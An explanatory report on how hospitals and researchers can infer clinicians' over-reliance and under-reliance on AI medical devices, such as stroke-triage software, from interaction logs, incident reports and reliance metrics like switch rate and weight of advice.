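# Detecting overtrust and mistrust in clinicians who use AI medical devices from records of their interaction

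## Trust, reliance and error when clinicians use AI devices

A clinician overtrusts an AI medical device when they trust it more than its performance on the task warrants, and mistrusts it when they trust it less than that performance warrants. Either can harm patients, because the clinician may act on a wrong result or discard a correct one. Nobody can observe trust directly, but devices and the hospital systems around them keep interaction logs, which are time-stamped records of what the device showed and what the user did with it. Researchers, manufacturers and hospitals hope to learn from these logs whether clinicians rely on AI too much, too little or about the right amount, but quite different failures can produce similar logs.

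### Three failures around one scan

Suppose a patient arrives at an emergency department with sudden weakness down one side. A CT scan of the brain's arteries goes to the radiologist's worklist and to software that checks it for a large vessel occlusion, a blockage of a large artery in the brain and a common cause of stroke. If the software detects a suspected blockage, it raises a flag, an output that marks the case as positive or urgent, so that someone reads the scan sooner. The radiologist reads the scan and signs a report.

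Over-reliance is following AI output that is wrong. For example, the software flags an occlusion although the artery is open, and the radiologist looks at the marked scan and reports an occlusion. Under-reliance is rejecting or ignoring AI output that is right, as when a radiologist who has seen a dozen false flags that week dismisses one that marks a real occlusion.

Now suppose that no flag appears. The radiologist concludes that the scan is normal, but the patient has a blockage in an artery that the software does not examine. The software has worked as designed, and the radiologist has misunderstood what the absence of a flag means. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, warned health care providers about this danger in *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion* (2022). It said that information from real-world use suggested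 that providers might not know what these tools are for, and that misdiagnosis, injury or death could result. The tools only help decide which scans to read first. They cannot rule out a blockage, some do not cover every artery in the brain, and a physician must still interpret the scans they do not flag.

Mistaking "no flag" for "normal" is a use error, an action or failure to act that leads to a result other than the one the manufacturer intended or the user expected. The FDA's draft guidance *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions* (2022) defined use error more narrowly, counting only cases that did or could cause harm and that did not stem solely from device failure. The agency has since finalised that document and updated the definitions in its main human factors guidance, *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2026).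 According to the consultancy Research Collective, the new definitions follow the international standards more closely. The first, broader definition is more practical for work with logs, because a log seldom records whether anyone was harmed.

The term "use error" does not assign blame. A poorly designed device may have caused the error, according to the FDA's *Human Factors* page on incident reporting, and other users may repeat it. Deliberately violating the instructions is classed separately, as abnormal use.

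### Trust as an attitude, reliance as behaviour

Most of this vocabulary comes from research on pilots, ship crews and plant operators. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), define trust as the attitude that an agent, which may be a person or a machine, will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the behaviour that may follow. In their account, which draws on social psychology, beliefs about the system shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on it, and that intention leads to reliance if circumstances allow. A log records the behaviour, but not the beliefs, trust or intention behind it.

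Parasuraman and Riley (1997) named two kinds of behaviour towards automation. "Misuse", which later writers call over-reliance, is relying on automation too much, which leads people to monitor it poorly or make biased decisions. "Disuse" is neglecting or underusing it. "Misuse" in this sense has little to do with using a device for the wrong purpose. Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit the controllers offered.

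Many factors besides trust affect whether someone follows a machine, so their behaviour alone doesn't show how much they trust it. Lee and See list workload, self-confidence, shortage of time and the effort of engaging the system. A junior doctor who has little trust in sepsis alerts may still respond to every one because the ward's protocol requires it. Raees and Papangelis (2026) note in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that a person may have to rely on a system without trusting it highly.

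BoneXpert automates the rating of bone age, which radiologists otherwise do by eye. *Trust in Clinical AI* (Browne, Bakker and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey in which 82% of the radiologists who use BoneXpert still assess the radiographs themselves to some degree. Some may doubt the program, while others may trust it but check anyway because they are responsible for the report. The checking looks the same in either case, and Browne and colleagues accept the general point that no specific behaviour is enough to infer trust.

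Trust is still relevant to behaviour. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025), 223 dermatologists completed questionnaires and classified images of skin lesions as benign or malignant, first alone and then with AI advice. Dermatologists more inclined to trust technology in general reported more trust in the system and, through that trust, relied on it more (an indirect effect of 0.024, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.008 to 0.042). This tendency across a group does not justify inferring one doctor's trust from that doctor's decisions.

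Trust can also be misplaced in more than one way. Lee and See distinguish three properties of trust: calibration, resolution and specificity. Calibration is the match between trust and a system's capabilities. Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. A radiologist who trusts an excellent tool and a mediocre one almost equally has poor resolution. Specificity is how far trust attaches to particular functions of a system rather than to the whole. The radiologist who took "no flag" for "normal" may have judged fairly how well the software handles the arteries it covers, then extended that judgement to an artery it does not cover. This kind of use error can result from overtrust, but ignorance of the labelling would also produce it.

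Writers use "mistrust" in different ways. Some apply it to any trust that is out of line with performance, including overtrust. Peters and Visser treat it as a synonym of distrust, which Lee and See define as trust that falls short of what the automation can do. This report uses the narrower sense, in which mistrust is always a mismatch with performance, so a doctor who thinks poorly of a poor device does not count as mistrustful. *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence*, by contrast, discusses when mistrust is misplaced, which implies that it can also be well placed.

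### The four outcomes

Reliance becomes good or bad only once the correctness of the output enters the picture. Crossing the two gives four outcomes.

| | Clinician follows the output | Clinician departs from the output |
|---|---|---|
| **AI output is right** | Correct acceptance | Under-reliance |
| **AI output is wrong** | Over-reliance | Correct override |

Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is right and departing from it when it is wrong. It covers two of the four outcomes, correct acceptance and correct override, where an override is a final decision that departs from the AI output. Neither an override nor an acceptance is therefore a sign of trouble in itself. A hospital that counts only how often its doctors accept the software's output is mixing correct acceptances with acceptances of wrong output.

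Filling in the rows requires a reference standard to judge whether the output was right. The standard is the best available answer about what the patient had, such as the result of a later scan or an expert panel's verdict. Routine logs often lack one when the doctor signs.

The table is also a simplification. When there are more than two possible diagnoses, a doctor can depart from a wrong output and still give a wrong answer. The "follows" column combines doctors whom the AI persuaded with doctors who would have said the same without it. Separating them requires a first judgement, which is the clinician's decision recorded before the AI output appears. Studies differ in whether they collect a first judgement and in what they compute from it. The table has no place for use errors where the device produced no output on the matter that went wrong, as with the uncovered artery.

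Over-reliance is often attributed to automation bias, the tendency to give automated advice more weight than the evidence supports, whether by acting on wrong advice or by missing what the system missed. AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, considers automation bias a particular risk under time pressure or high workload. It distinguishes this bias from automation complacency, the poor monitoring that develops when a system rarely errs. But over-reliance is an outcome that can have other causes. A careful radiologist who accepts wrong advice about a blurred scan might have made the same mistake without the software.

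### What following means for different devices

According to AHRQ, clinicians are moving from making decisions to reviewing AI outputs, which they accept, reject or revise. What counts as acceptance depends on the device.

| Kind of device | Example | What following means |
|---|---|---|
| Queue triage | Flag for a suspected blockage in a brain artery | Reading the flagged scan sooner |
| Concurrent reader | Mark on a chest radiograph, visible during reading | Reporting the marked finding, or reporting nothing where no mark appears |
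| Treatment recommendation | Proposed antidepressant | Prescribing what the tool proposes |
| Risk alert | Warning that a patient may have sepsis | Examining or treating the patient in response |
| Drafted text | Proposed reply to a patient's message | Sending the draft with little or no change |

Triage is the easiest of these to misjudge. A radiologist who opens a flagged scan at once and reports no occlusion has used the tool as intended, even though the report contradicts the flag. Comparing flags with final reports is still worthwhile, but it measures agreement about the diagnosis, which the tool is not meant to determine.

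The person who receives a risk alert may not be the one who acts on it. For example, nurses are the primary users of Sepsis Watch, a hospital system that Browne and colleagues mention, but treatment may need a doctor's order. With treatment recommendations, there may be no single right answer, since two sound clinicians can choose different drugs for the same patient. Drafted text is rarely just accepted or rejected. A doctor may keep nine sentences of a draft and correct the tenth, which held the wrong dose. Lee and See acknowledge that reliance is often a matter of degree and that treating it as on or off is a convenience.

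The problem of reliance is the same whether or not decision support software is legally a medical device. JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* summarises the FDA's 2026 guidance on such software, under which some programs that recommend orders or match patients to guidelines may fall outside device regulation, while software for time-critical decisions stays within it.

### Accuracy, prevalence and the meaning of a flag

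How much trust a device warrants depends on its accuracy, and no single number expresses that. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the device flags. Specificity is the share of patients without it whom the device leaves unflagged. Prevalence is how common the condition is among the patients examined. A doctor looking at a flag needs a further quantity, the positive predictive value, which is the share of flags that are correct:

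positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

A hypothetical tool detects blockages with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. A stroke centre runs it on 1,000 scans, 100 of which show a blockage. The tool flags 90 of those 100 and also 90 of the 900 scans without a blockage, so half of its 180 flags are correct. A second hospital scans patients on much weaker suspicion, and only 10 of its 1,000 patients have a blockage. There the tool flags 9 of those 10 and 99 of the other 990, so only 9 of its 108 flags, about 8%, are correct.

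A radiologist who never made a mistake would override 50% of the flags at the first hospital and 92% at the second. Someone who saw only the override rates might wrongly infer severe mistrust at the second hospital. But false flags can also cause real mistrust. Parasuraman and Riley found that false alarms are a common cause of disuse, and that they often occur because whoever set the alarm's threshold ignored how rare the condition was.

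The absence of a flag misleads in the other direction. At the stroke centre, 810 of the 820 unflagged scans show no blockage, so a radiologist who treated every unflagged scan as clear would be right about almost 99% of them but would miss 10 of the 100 patients with a blockage.

### Why questionnaires are not enough

Trust is an attitude, and there is no real substitute for asking clinicians whether they trust a device. But researchers often have to use questionnaires that were adapted from other fields and not validated for AI (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2025, *To Trust or Distrust AI*). Browne and colleagues add that surveys are poorly suited to showing how trust changes, and it may change a good deal between a device's first week and its second year.

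Even a flawless trust questionnaire would not show whether clinicians use a device safely. Raees and Papangelis, reviewing 22 experiments, conclude that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether people rely on AI appropriately; someone may rate a system highly just because it tends to agree with them. Ratings also usually concern the device in general, and a doctor with a sensible overall opinion of it can still accept a bad output in a particular case and harm the patient.

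Regulators have accordingly framed their concern in terms of what people do. The EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to supply high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of a possible tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much. In its 2026 guidance, according to JD Supra's summary, the FDA likewise warns that automation bias can lead clinicians to over-rely on software, especially when time is short, and stresses independent review. Both regulators rely on a human reviewer to catch the machine's errors, but AHRQ cautions that people are not always effective or consistent reviewers. A hospital can find out whether its own reviewers are effective and consistent only by examining what they did with the outputs, especially the wrong ones. Tests before marketing cannot settle this because, as the FDA noted in its stroke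 letter, a device's performance in clinical practice may not match the data from before its release.

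## What the records of use contain and how use errors show in them

A hospital usually has to combine records from several systems to find out what its clinicians did with an AI output, and most of those systems keep the records for some other purpose. In the earlier stroke software example, the AI device stores its own output, the image viewer stores clicks and scrolling, the electronic health record stores who opened which chart, and the radiologist's conclusion is in a free-text report. Some devices hold more of this in one place. *Role of Large Clinical Datasets From Physiologic Monitors in Improving the Safety* describes a patient monitor whose audit log time-stamps both alarms and clinicians' actions, such as silencing an alarm or changing its limits.

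### From the device's output to the patient's outcome

The sequence begins with the device log, which needs to record the output (flag or no flag), the score behind it, the threshold in force, the software version, and the time the output reached the user. Without version numbers, an analyst who sees overrides double in March cannot tell whether the doctors' behavior changed or the product did. *From model failure to system harm*, a review of how AI errors reach patients, cites an analysis in which 44.9% of FDA-approved radiology AI devices had received software updates. An update can change the screen as well as the algorithm, and it may reach hospitals without new tests on users. According to Al-Faruque (2026), in *FDA provides additional examples, clarity in human factors guidance*, the maker of a modified device can consider giving the FDA a rationale instead of new test data if it has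 objective evidence that the existing risk controls still work.

Device logs can mislead in other ways. The logged time may be when the calculation finished, minutes before anyone could see the result. The log may also leave the result blank both for scans the device judged negative and for scans it failed to process. If an analyst reads every blank as negative, a radiologist who diagnoses a blockage on an unprocessed scan will be counted as overriding the device, even though it gave no advice.

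The viewer also records events such as opening the alert, hovering the pointer over it and scrolling through the images. These come closest to showing attention, but their detail depends on what the vendor chose to store. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, the lung-clot study by Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), linked such events to hospital records. Every hover was recorded as lasting exactly one minute, probably because of how the software rounds time, and this figure does not measure how long anyone looked.

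According to *Narrative Review of Electronic Health Record Systems in Anesthesia*, the health record's audit log shows who logged in, when and from where, what they viewed, and what they entered or changed. Hospitals keep these logs mainly to protect privacy. *Opportunities to use electronic health record audit logs to improve cancer care* cautions that clinicians and researchers must verify that conclusions drawn from them match real behaviour. The usual check is to have an observer time what clinicians do.

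*Using event logs to observe interactions with electronic health records* (Rule, Melnick and Apathy, 2022) reviewed 102 articles and found only eight that reported results from validating their measures. Validation is difficult partly because analysts must infer activities from clicks. A doctor who looks at laboratory results while answering a patient's message could be reviewing the chart or handling messages. Pauses are also ambiguous, and the rules for them vary widely. Epic, a large vendor of health records, stops counting time as active after a 5-second pause. Its competitor Cerner allows 45 seconds, or counts a minute as active if it contains enough typing, clicking or mouse movement. Researchers who wrote their own rules used cut-offs from 30 seconds to 5 minutes.

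If a doctor spends three minutes reading a sepsis alert and the related notes without touching the mouse, almost none of that time counts as active use under the 5-second rule, but all of it counts under a 5-minute rule. Anyone comparing how long doctors at two hospitals spend with alerts should first check that both hospitals used the same rule.

The clinician's decision appears in the final report or order. A signed radiology report may combine a trainee's draft with a senior doctor's corrections, so the signature does not identify who responded to the AI's flag. An order for blood cultures shows what the doctor did after a sepsis alert, but the doctor might have ordered them anyway.

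The last part of the record is the outcome, which may be a later scan, a discharge diagnosis or a death. Hospitals have the least outcome data on patients who do not return. Someone sent home with a missed blockage may go to another hospital the next day, and the case will look like a correct negative in the first hospital's records.

### An invented case

The table follows one patient through these systems. Each time is the one that the system's own clock gave.

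| Time | Source | Entry | What the entry supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 02:07:50 | Image archive | Archive sends scan to AI device | The device should receive the scan within seconds |
| 02:09:40 | Device log | Version 3.2 receives scan | Which version produced the output |
| 02:12:05 | Device log | Suspected blockage, right side, score 0.81; flag sent | The output was positive; nobody has necessarily seen it |
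| 02:11:20 | Viewer | Scan opened under Dr A's login | The images were on a screen, probably in front of Dr A |
| 02:11:52 | Viewer | Pointer rests on the flag's preview for 2 seconds | The flag had reached the screen; Dr A may have read it |
| 02:12:10 to 02:14:30 | Viewer | Scrolling through the arteries on both sides | Dr A had the chance to check the marked artery |
| 02:21:40 | Report | "No large vessel occlusion", signed by Dr A | The final decision contradicts the flag |
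| 02:24:15 | Health-record audit log | Emergency doctor opens report | The conclusion was available to the treating team |
| 09:30:00 | Later scan | Blockage in the marked artery | The flag was probably right |

The recorded times must come from clocks that disagree, because they show the pointer resting on the flag's preview 13 seconds before the device sent the flag. The archive sent the scan at 02:07:50 and the device logged its arrival at 02:09:40, so if the transfer took about five seconds, the device's clock was about 105 seconds ahead. The device therefore sent the flag about a minute before Dr A opened the scan. The uncorrected times put the flag 45 seconds after Dr A opened the scan, which would suggest that Dr A began reading without any influence from the AI.

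With the clocks corrected, the case looks like under-reliance, because the device flagged a blockage, Dr A reported none, and a later scan showed one. But the clot could have formed or moved during the seven hours between the scans, so an expert would have to review the first scan to find out whether the blockage was already visible. No entry explains why Dr A disagreed with the device. Dr A may distrust the software, or may have phoned a specialist who judged the artery open. The entries suggest that Dr A overrode a flag that was probably right, but they don't show how much Dr A trusts the device.

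### Joining the sources

An analyst who wants thousands of such sequences has to join the sources automatically. The safest key for matching patients' records is the examination number, because a patient may have three scans in a week, and a join on the patient's name could pair Monday's flag with Thursday's report. Matching is harder for emergency patients, because a hospital may register an unidentified person under a temporary number and merge the records later.

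Clinicians can be harder to match than patients, since a vendor's log may give only a name. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues matched identifiers exactly where they could, then accepted names that were at least 85% similar, and used a language model for the difficult cases. They found that 889 combinations of name and identifier belonged to 843 radiologists. Errors at this step hardly affect a hospital's overall override rate, but they can make a finding about one person wrong. If the program merges a doctor who rejects most flags with a namesake who accepts nearly all of them, the combined record looks ordinary. Shared logins cause a similar problem because they record several people's actions under one account.

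Differences between system clocks need correcting, as in the invented case. Hospitals can avoid most of these differences by setting all their systems to a common time server. Where they have not, the analyst can compare the times that two systems recorded for the same event, and has to repeat the comparison because clocks drift.

The diagnosis then has to be extracted from the free text. A program must classify "no evidence of occlusion" as negative, "known occlusion, unchanged" as positive but old, and "cannot exclude occlusion" as neither. Small error rates matter a great deal here because disagreement between doctor and device is often rare. If the radiologist disagrees with the AI on 30 of 1,000 scans and the program reverses the meaning of 2% of reports, it will record about 19 of the 970 agreements as disagreements, along with about 29 of the 30 real disagreements. Around 40% of the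 48 or so overrides in the data will therefore be the program's errors.

In this example, a person can read the 48 reports in an afternoon and discard the false ones. They could also read a random sample of the apparent agreements to estimate how many real overrides the program missed.

### What the joined record leaves out

The most important information missing from the records for judging reliance is the doctor's first judgement, made before the AI output appeared. The order of events is a poor substitute. In the lung-clot study, the alert usually arrived after the radiologist had opened the scan, so some radiologists may already have formed a view, but no system recorded that view.

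The records also omit verbal advice. A junior doctor may override a flag because a consultant said to, and the override will be recorded under the junior doctor's name. In 22 of the articles that Rule and colleagues reviewed, researchers acknowledged that clinical work also takes place outside the health record, and in 15 they called for interviews or similar methods to understand the context and motives behind what they had observed.

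Whether the clinician saw the output is often uncertain too. A display event shows only that the software sent something to a screen, where another window may have covered it. Looking at the output also doesn't mean the clinician checked it carefully. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports a warning from Marcus Schabacker, the head of the US nonprofit ECRI, about AI-assisted reading of X-rays. A hospital can require a clinician to look at each image, but it can't tell from a brief glance how often reviewers catch serious errors. The hospital also has to decide what the reviewer should check and audit whether the check works.

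Records of use can overstate or understate the time clinicians spend working in the health record. *Evaluating the Impact of a Point-of-Care Cardiometabolic Clinical Decision Support Tool* acknowledges that its audit data may have counted time spent examining or talking to a patient as time in the health record. Seventeen of the articles in Rule and colleagues' review argued that current measures may miss work, such as when a clinician reads without clicking.

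Gaps in the records do the most harm when they are concentrated in particular kinds of cases. If a hospital's radiologists view the most urgent stroke scans on the scanner's own console, for example, and the console sends nothing to the viewer log, the log will be complete for routine cases and empty for those in which a wrong decision has the worst consequences. Dropping the incomplete cases would make the conclusions unrepresentative, so an analyst should at least report how many were dropped and compare their urgency, time of day and outcome with those of the rest.

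### Errors of perception, understanding and action

Even a complete sequence needs interpretation, because a wrong decision may have little to do with trust. Usability engineers, who design devices that people can operate safely, sort use errors by the stage at which they arise. The 2016 edition of the FDA's human factors guidance breaks down each step of a task into what the user perceives, how they interpret it, and what they physically do.

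Suppose the stroke software puts a small grey mark beside scans it could not analyse. A radiologist who overlooks the mark makes an error of perception. If she sees it but takes it to mean "normal", she makes an error of understanding. If she knows what it means but clicks on the wrong patient's row, she makes an error of action. All three errors could lead to the same wrong report, but the first calls for a more visible mark, the second for clearer wording, and the third for more space between the rows. The FDA considers interface changes usually more effective than new labelling or training, since the label may not be at hand and training depends on memory.

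A log alone rarely shows the class of error. The guidance suggests observing people using a device and asking them what they were doing and why. It also notes that use errors often surprise analysts, so it recommends that manufacturers test devices in simulated use. Similarly, searching logs for known patterns will not find errors that nobody has anticipated.

Deliberate misuse falls outside these classes, though the boundary is not obvious. IEC's *Medical devices* (2020), the International Electrotechnical Commission's usability standard IEC 62366-1, treats use errors as part of normal use. It counts use as abnormal only if it is deliberate and beyond any further reasonable control by the manufacturer through the interface. Its examples are reckless use, sabotage and deliberate disregard of safety information. The FDA's guidance counts bad habits as a use hazard if the manufacturer anticipated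 them and could have designed against them. According to the Johner Institute, a consultancy, the risk-management standard ISO 14971 likewise requires manufacturers to document reasonably foreseeable misuse.

Every nurse on a ward might dismiss a confirmation box within half a second because it appears for every patient. The nurses act deliberately, but a better design would probably change what they do, so "abnormal use" seems the wrong label. The label would be easier to defend if only one nurse did this and had been warned about it. In both cases, the log records the half-second dismissal but not the nurse's intention.

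### Traces of use error

Some patterns are still worth searching for. For each class, the table gives possible traces and an explanation for them that involves no error.

| Class | Trace in the log | Use error that could leave it | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Repeated entry of the same value | The user did not notice that the device had accepted the first entry | The nurse measured three times, or the network sent one message three times |
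| Perception | Wrong-patient input: the scan and the open chart have different identifiers | The user overlooked the name on the screen | The patient arrived unidentified and had a temporary number |
| Understanding | Use outside the intended population, such as a child's scan in a tool for adults | The user did not know the limit | The hospital sends every scan to the tool, and nobody used this output |
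| Understanding | An action that contradicts the displayed output | The user misread what the score meant | The clinician understood the output and had good reason to disagree |
| Action | Rapid reversal: "accept", then "reject" two seconds later | The user clicked the wrong button and corrected it | The clinician accepted, then noticed something new in the image |
| Action | A skipped confirmation | The user left out a required step | A keyboard shortcut confirmed the order without creating an entry |

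The class assigned to an error is only a first guess. A doctor may open the wrong patient's chart by misreading a name or clicking the wrong row, and may skip a confirmation by accident or because they misunderstand its purpose.

The traces also differ in how strongly they indicate a use error. Use outside the intended population is the easiest to establish, because it requires only a date of birth, the device's labelling and evidence that someone acted on the output. A mismatch between scan and chart is nearly as strong once the analyst has ruled out temporary numbers. Rapid reversals are weaker evidence about any one case but can be informative across many. If twenty doctors reverse themselves on the same screen and hardly ever on others, the most likely cause is that screen's layout. An action that contradicts the output is the weakest trace in the table, because every correct override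 also contradicts the output.

Errors of understanding may leave no trace in the records. If a radiologist takes "no flag" to mean "normal", the log shows that the device raised no flag and the radiologist reported no blockage, as it does for hundreds of correctly reported scans. Only an outcome discovered later, or a conversation with the radiologist, would expose the mistake.

### What reports to the FDA capture

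Incident reports begin with an event that somebody noticed. In the United States, device manufacturers and hospitals must report certain deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions. The FDA collects these reports in a public database called MAUDE.

The best-known figures on use problems are now dated. They come from an analysis of 266 events involving machine-learning devices, reported between January 2015 and October 2021. The researchers attributed 248 events (93%) mainly to the device and 18 (7%) to the way someone used it. Patients or consumers were harmed in 43 events (16%). Harm occurred in 10 of the 18 use problems (56%) and 33 of the 248 device problems (13%), a relative risk of 4.2 (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 7).

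A broken machine is a reportable malfunction even if nobody was hurt, whereas a harmless slip by a user probably goes unreported in most cases, so these reports don't show that use errors in general are four times as dangerous as device faults. If staff reported only one in ten of the harmless use problems, there would have been about 80 of them instead of 8, and the share of use problems with harm would fall from 56% to 11%.

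The sample also contains little about clinicians weighing AI advice. One model of mammography machine accounted for 184 of the 266 events, most of them mechanical. Eleven of the 18 use problems concerned settings, positioning or other input. In one, a person planning radiotherapy at home on a small laptop seems to have moved the target area with an accidental click, and the later review did not catch it. Five of the other seven involved consumers whose portable heart monitor reported a normal rhythm while they were having a heart attack, which the device cannot detect. They misunderstood the device in much the same way as a radiologist who assumes that an unflagged scan is normal.

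Later analyses are larger but not much more informative about use. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to a set of 823 AI devices. Fewer than five devices accounted for over 98% of the reports. No report gave the place of the event, and 73% did not show whether the reporter was a health professional. Some reports under "malfunction" described mistakes by users, such as measuring blood glucose with an expired test strip. *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) counted over 1,460 events from 2015 to 2024, about 92% of which involved malfunctions. Because events reported as malfunctions can include use errors, this high percentage is poor evidence that users rarely make mistakes.

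The reports often do not show whether AI was involved. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024) examined 429 reports and judged 108 (25.2%) potentially related to AI, while 148 (34.5%) held too little information to decide. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) describes a navigation system for sinus surgery. The FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury before the manufacturer added AI to the system, and at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events afterwards. The system's current owner says the reports show only that surgeons were using it when something went wrong, and Reuters acknowledges that they cannot establish what role AI played.

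The most recent evidence suggests a link between recalls and problems in use. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices, of which 43 had been recalled. They combined American incident reports with safety notices from 18 European countries. Usage problems, meaning use that departed from what the manufacturer expected, had been reported for 31 devices, and 12 of those had been recalled. In their model, devices with such problems had about three times the hazard of recall (a hazard ratio of 3.33), though the 95% credible interval of 0.97 to 10.71 just includes no effect. The paper describes these problems as the most frequent trigger of recalls, but its data show only that recalls were more common among devices with such problems on file, since a device could have a usage report and be recalled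 for something else.

Most reliance errors will never reach such a database. Over-reliance is hard to notice at the time because the doctor and the device agree, and if the correct diagnosis emerges weeks later, the error looks like an ordinary misdiagnosis. The device's wrong output may also not count as a malfunction. As Babic and colleagues point out, a device that gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease has not obviously failed if the patient turns out to be healthy. Only a comparison across many patients would show whether its probabilities are accurate, and each incident report covers a single event.

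Under-reliance is even less likely to be reported. Babic and colleagues imagine a triage tool that doctors ignore because they find it unhelpful. Nothing has malfunctioned, so nobody has a reason to file a report. The same would be true of a good tool that doctors ignore without cause. Incident reports also don't show how many times clinicians used the device, so a rate cannot be calculated from them. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found reported adverse events for only 5.2% of devices, which could mean that the other devices are safe, that hospitals seldom use them, or that nobody reports the events.

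Some organisations are trying to improve incident reports. Norway's health directorate, Helsedirektoratet, advises health services to adapt their internal incident systems so that staff can report both clinical and technical problems with AI. ECRI has opened its reporting network to AI. According to Health Data Management, it also has an FDA contract to help develop a way of evaluating AI devices in real-world use, and is seeking partner hospitals for this work. A hospital could make its own reports more useful by attaching the relevant part of the interaction log to each one, including the software version, the output on display and the clinician's actions. The full log would also give the total number of uses, which is needed to calculate the rate of reported problems.

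## Measuring reliance from recorded decisions

The rate at which the clinician and the AI agreed is the easiest measure to compute from a joined record, but it is also the least informative, because two competent readers of the same scans will agree on most of them. How much more an analyst can learn depends mainly on whether the record includes the judgement the clinician made before seeing the AI's output.

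### Records that hold a first judgement

Some workflows routinely produce a first judgement. In a second-reader arrangement, the radiologist commits to a reading, then sees the software's result and can revise the reading. The record of each case contains the first judgement, the AI output and the final decision.

When the first judgement and the AI output already match, the case reveals little. As *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or simply held the same view. The usual measures therefore start from the disagreements. The simplest is the switch rate:

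switch rate = changes to the AI's answer ÷ cases in which the first judgement and the AI output differ

Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, credit this measure to a 2019 study by Yin and colleagues and criticise the measure for not distinguishing switches that correct a mistake from switches that create one.

If the question has only two possible answers, exactly one party is right in every disagreement. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a separate measure for each situation:

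correct switching = changes to the AI's answer ÷ disagreements in which the AI was right

correct self-reliance = first judgements kept ÷ disagreements in which the clinician was right

Correct switching is also called relative AI reliance, and correct self-reliance is called relative self-reliance. A clinician who always defers to the AI scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and one who never defers scores the reverse, so both figures are needed to judge a clinician's reliance.

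Suppose two clinicians each disagree with the AI 100 times. The AI is right in 60 of those cases and the clinician in 40.

| | Clinician A | Clinician B |
|---|---|---|
| Switches when the AI was right (60 cases) | 36 | 21 |
| Switches when the clinician was right (40 cases) | 10 | 25 |
| Switch rate | 46% | 46% |
| Correct switching | 60% | 35% |
| Correct self-reliance | 75% | 37.5% |
| Correct first judgements | 40 | 40 |
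| Correct final decisions | 66 | 36 |

Both clinicians switch 46 times. A corrects 36 mistakes and makes 10 new ones, a net gain of 26 correct decisions. B corrects 21 and makes 25, a net loss of 4. Always accepting the AI's answer would have given 60 correct decisions, so A does better than the AI alone. B would have done better by either ignoring the AI or always accepting its answer.

These measures need many cases. If a clinician and an AI are each right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently, 200 cases will contain only about 18 in which the clinician is right and the AI is wrong. A clinician who keeps their initial answer in 14 of those 18 has a correct self-reliance of 78%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 52% to 94%. A hospital can therefore get a usable figure much sooner for a department than for an individual doctor.

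Asking clinicians for a first judgement may also change the care that the hospital is trying to measure. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which clinicians performed better when they saw the AI's recommendation before making their own assessment. This is only one study, but it gives hospitals a reason not to assume that asking for a first judgement is harmless.

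Doses and other continuous quantities need a different measure, because a doctor can move part of the way towards the advice. Weight of advice, which Campagner and colleagues trace to work by Harvey and Fischer in 1997, is the fraction of the distance covered:

weight of advice = (final value − first value) ÷ (AI's value − first value)

If a doctor intends to give 10 mg, the software proposes 20 mg and the doctor settles on 15 mg, the weight of advice is 0.5. Keeping to 10 mg gives 0 and accepting 20 mg gives 1. Moving away from the advice, to 8 mg, gives −0.2. Campagner and colleagues print the formula with absolute values, which would change −0.2 to +0.2 and make it look as if the doctor had moved towards the advice.

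The measure is unstable when the first value is close to the advice. A doctor who planned 19 mg, saw a proposal of 20 mg and chose 22 mg gets a weight of 3, and if the first value equals the advice, the weight is undefined. Researchers often cap the result, for example at −1 and 1. Weight of advice also doesn't reflect whether the advice was correct. If a doctor's first choice of 10 mg was right, a weight of 0.5 measures how far the doctor moved towards a mistake, so it makes sense to compute the weight separately for good and bad advice.

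### Records that hold only final decisions

Most hospital records contain the AI output and the signed decision but nothing recorded in between, so analysts can only count how often the two agree. They should at least count this separately for positive and negative outputs, which is called conditional agreement. It consists of the share of flags that the clinician reported as findings and the share of unflagged cases that the clinician reported as clear.

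Conditional agreement becomes much more useful next to the device's positive predictive value, the share of its flags that are correct. The flags that clinicians accept consist of true ones and false ones. The true flags consist of those that clinicians accept and those that they reject. Subtracting the second total from the first removes the accepted true flags, which appear in both:

agreement with flags − positive predictive value = accepted false flags − rejected true flags

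Every term is a share of all flags, and neither term on the right can be negative. So if agreement is higher than the positive predictive value, the share of false flags accepted is at least the difference. If agreement is lower, the share of true flags rejected is at least the difference.

Suppose the positive predictive value is 80% and clinicians agree with 92% of flags. Of every 100 flags, 80 are true and 20 are false, and clinicians accept 92. At most 80 of the accepted flags are true, so clinicians accepted at least 12 of the 20 false ones. They may have accepted all 20, in which case they also rejected 8 true flags.

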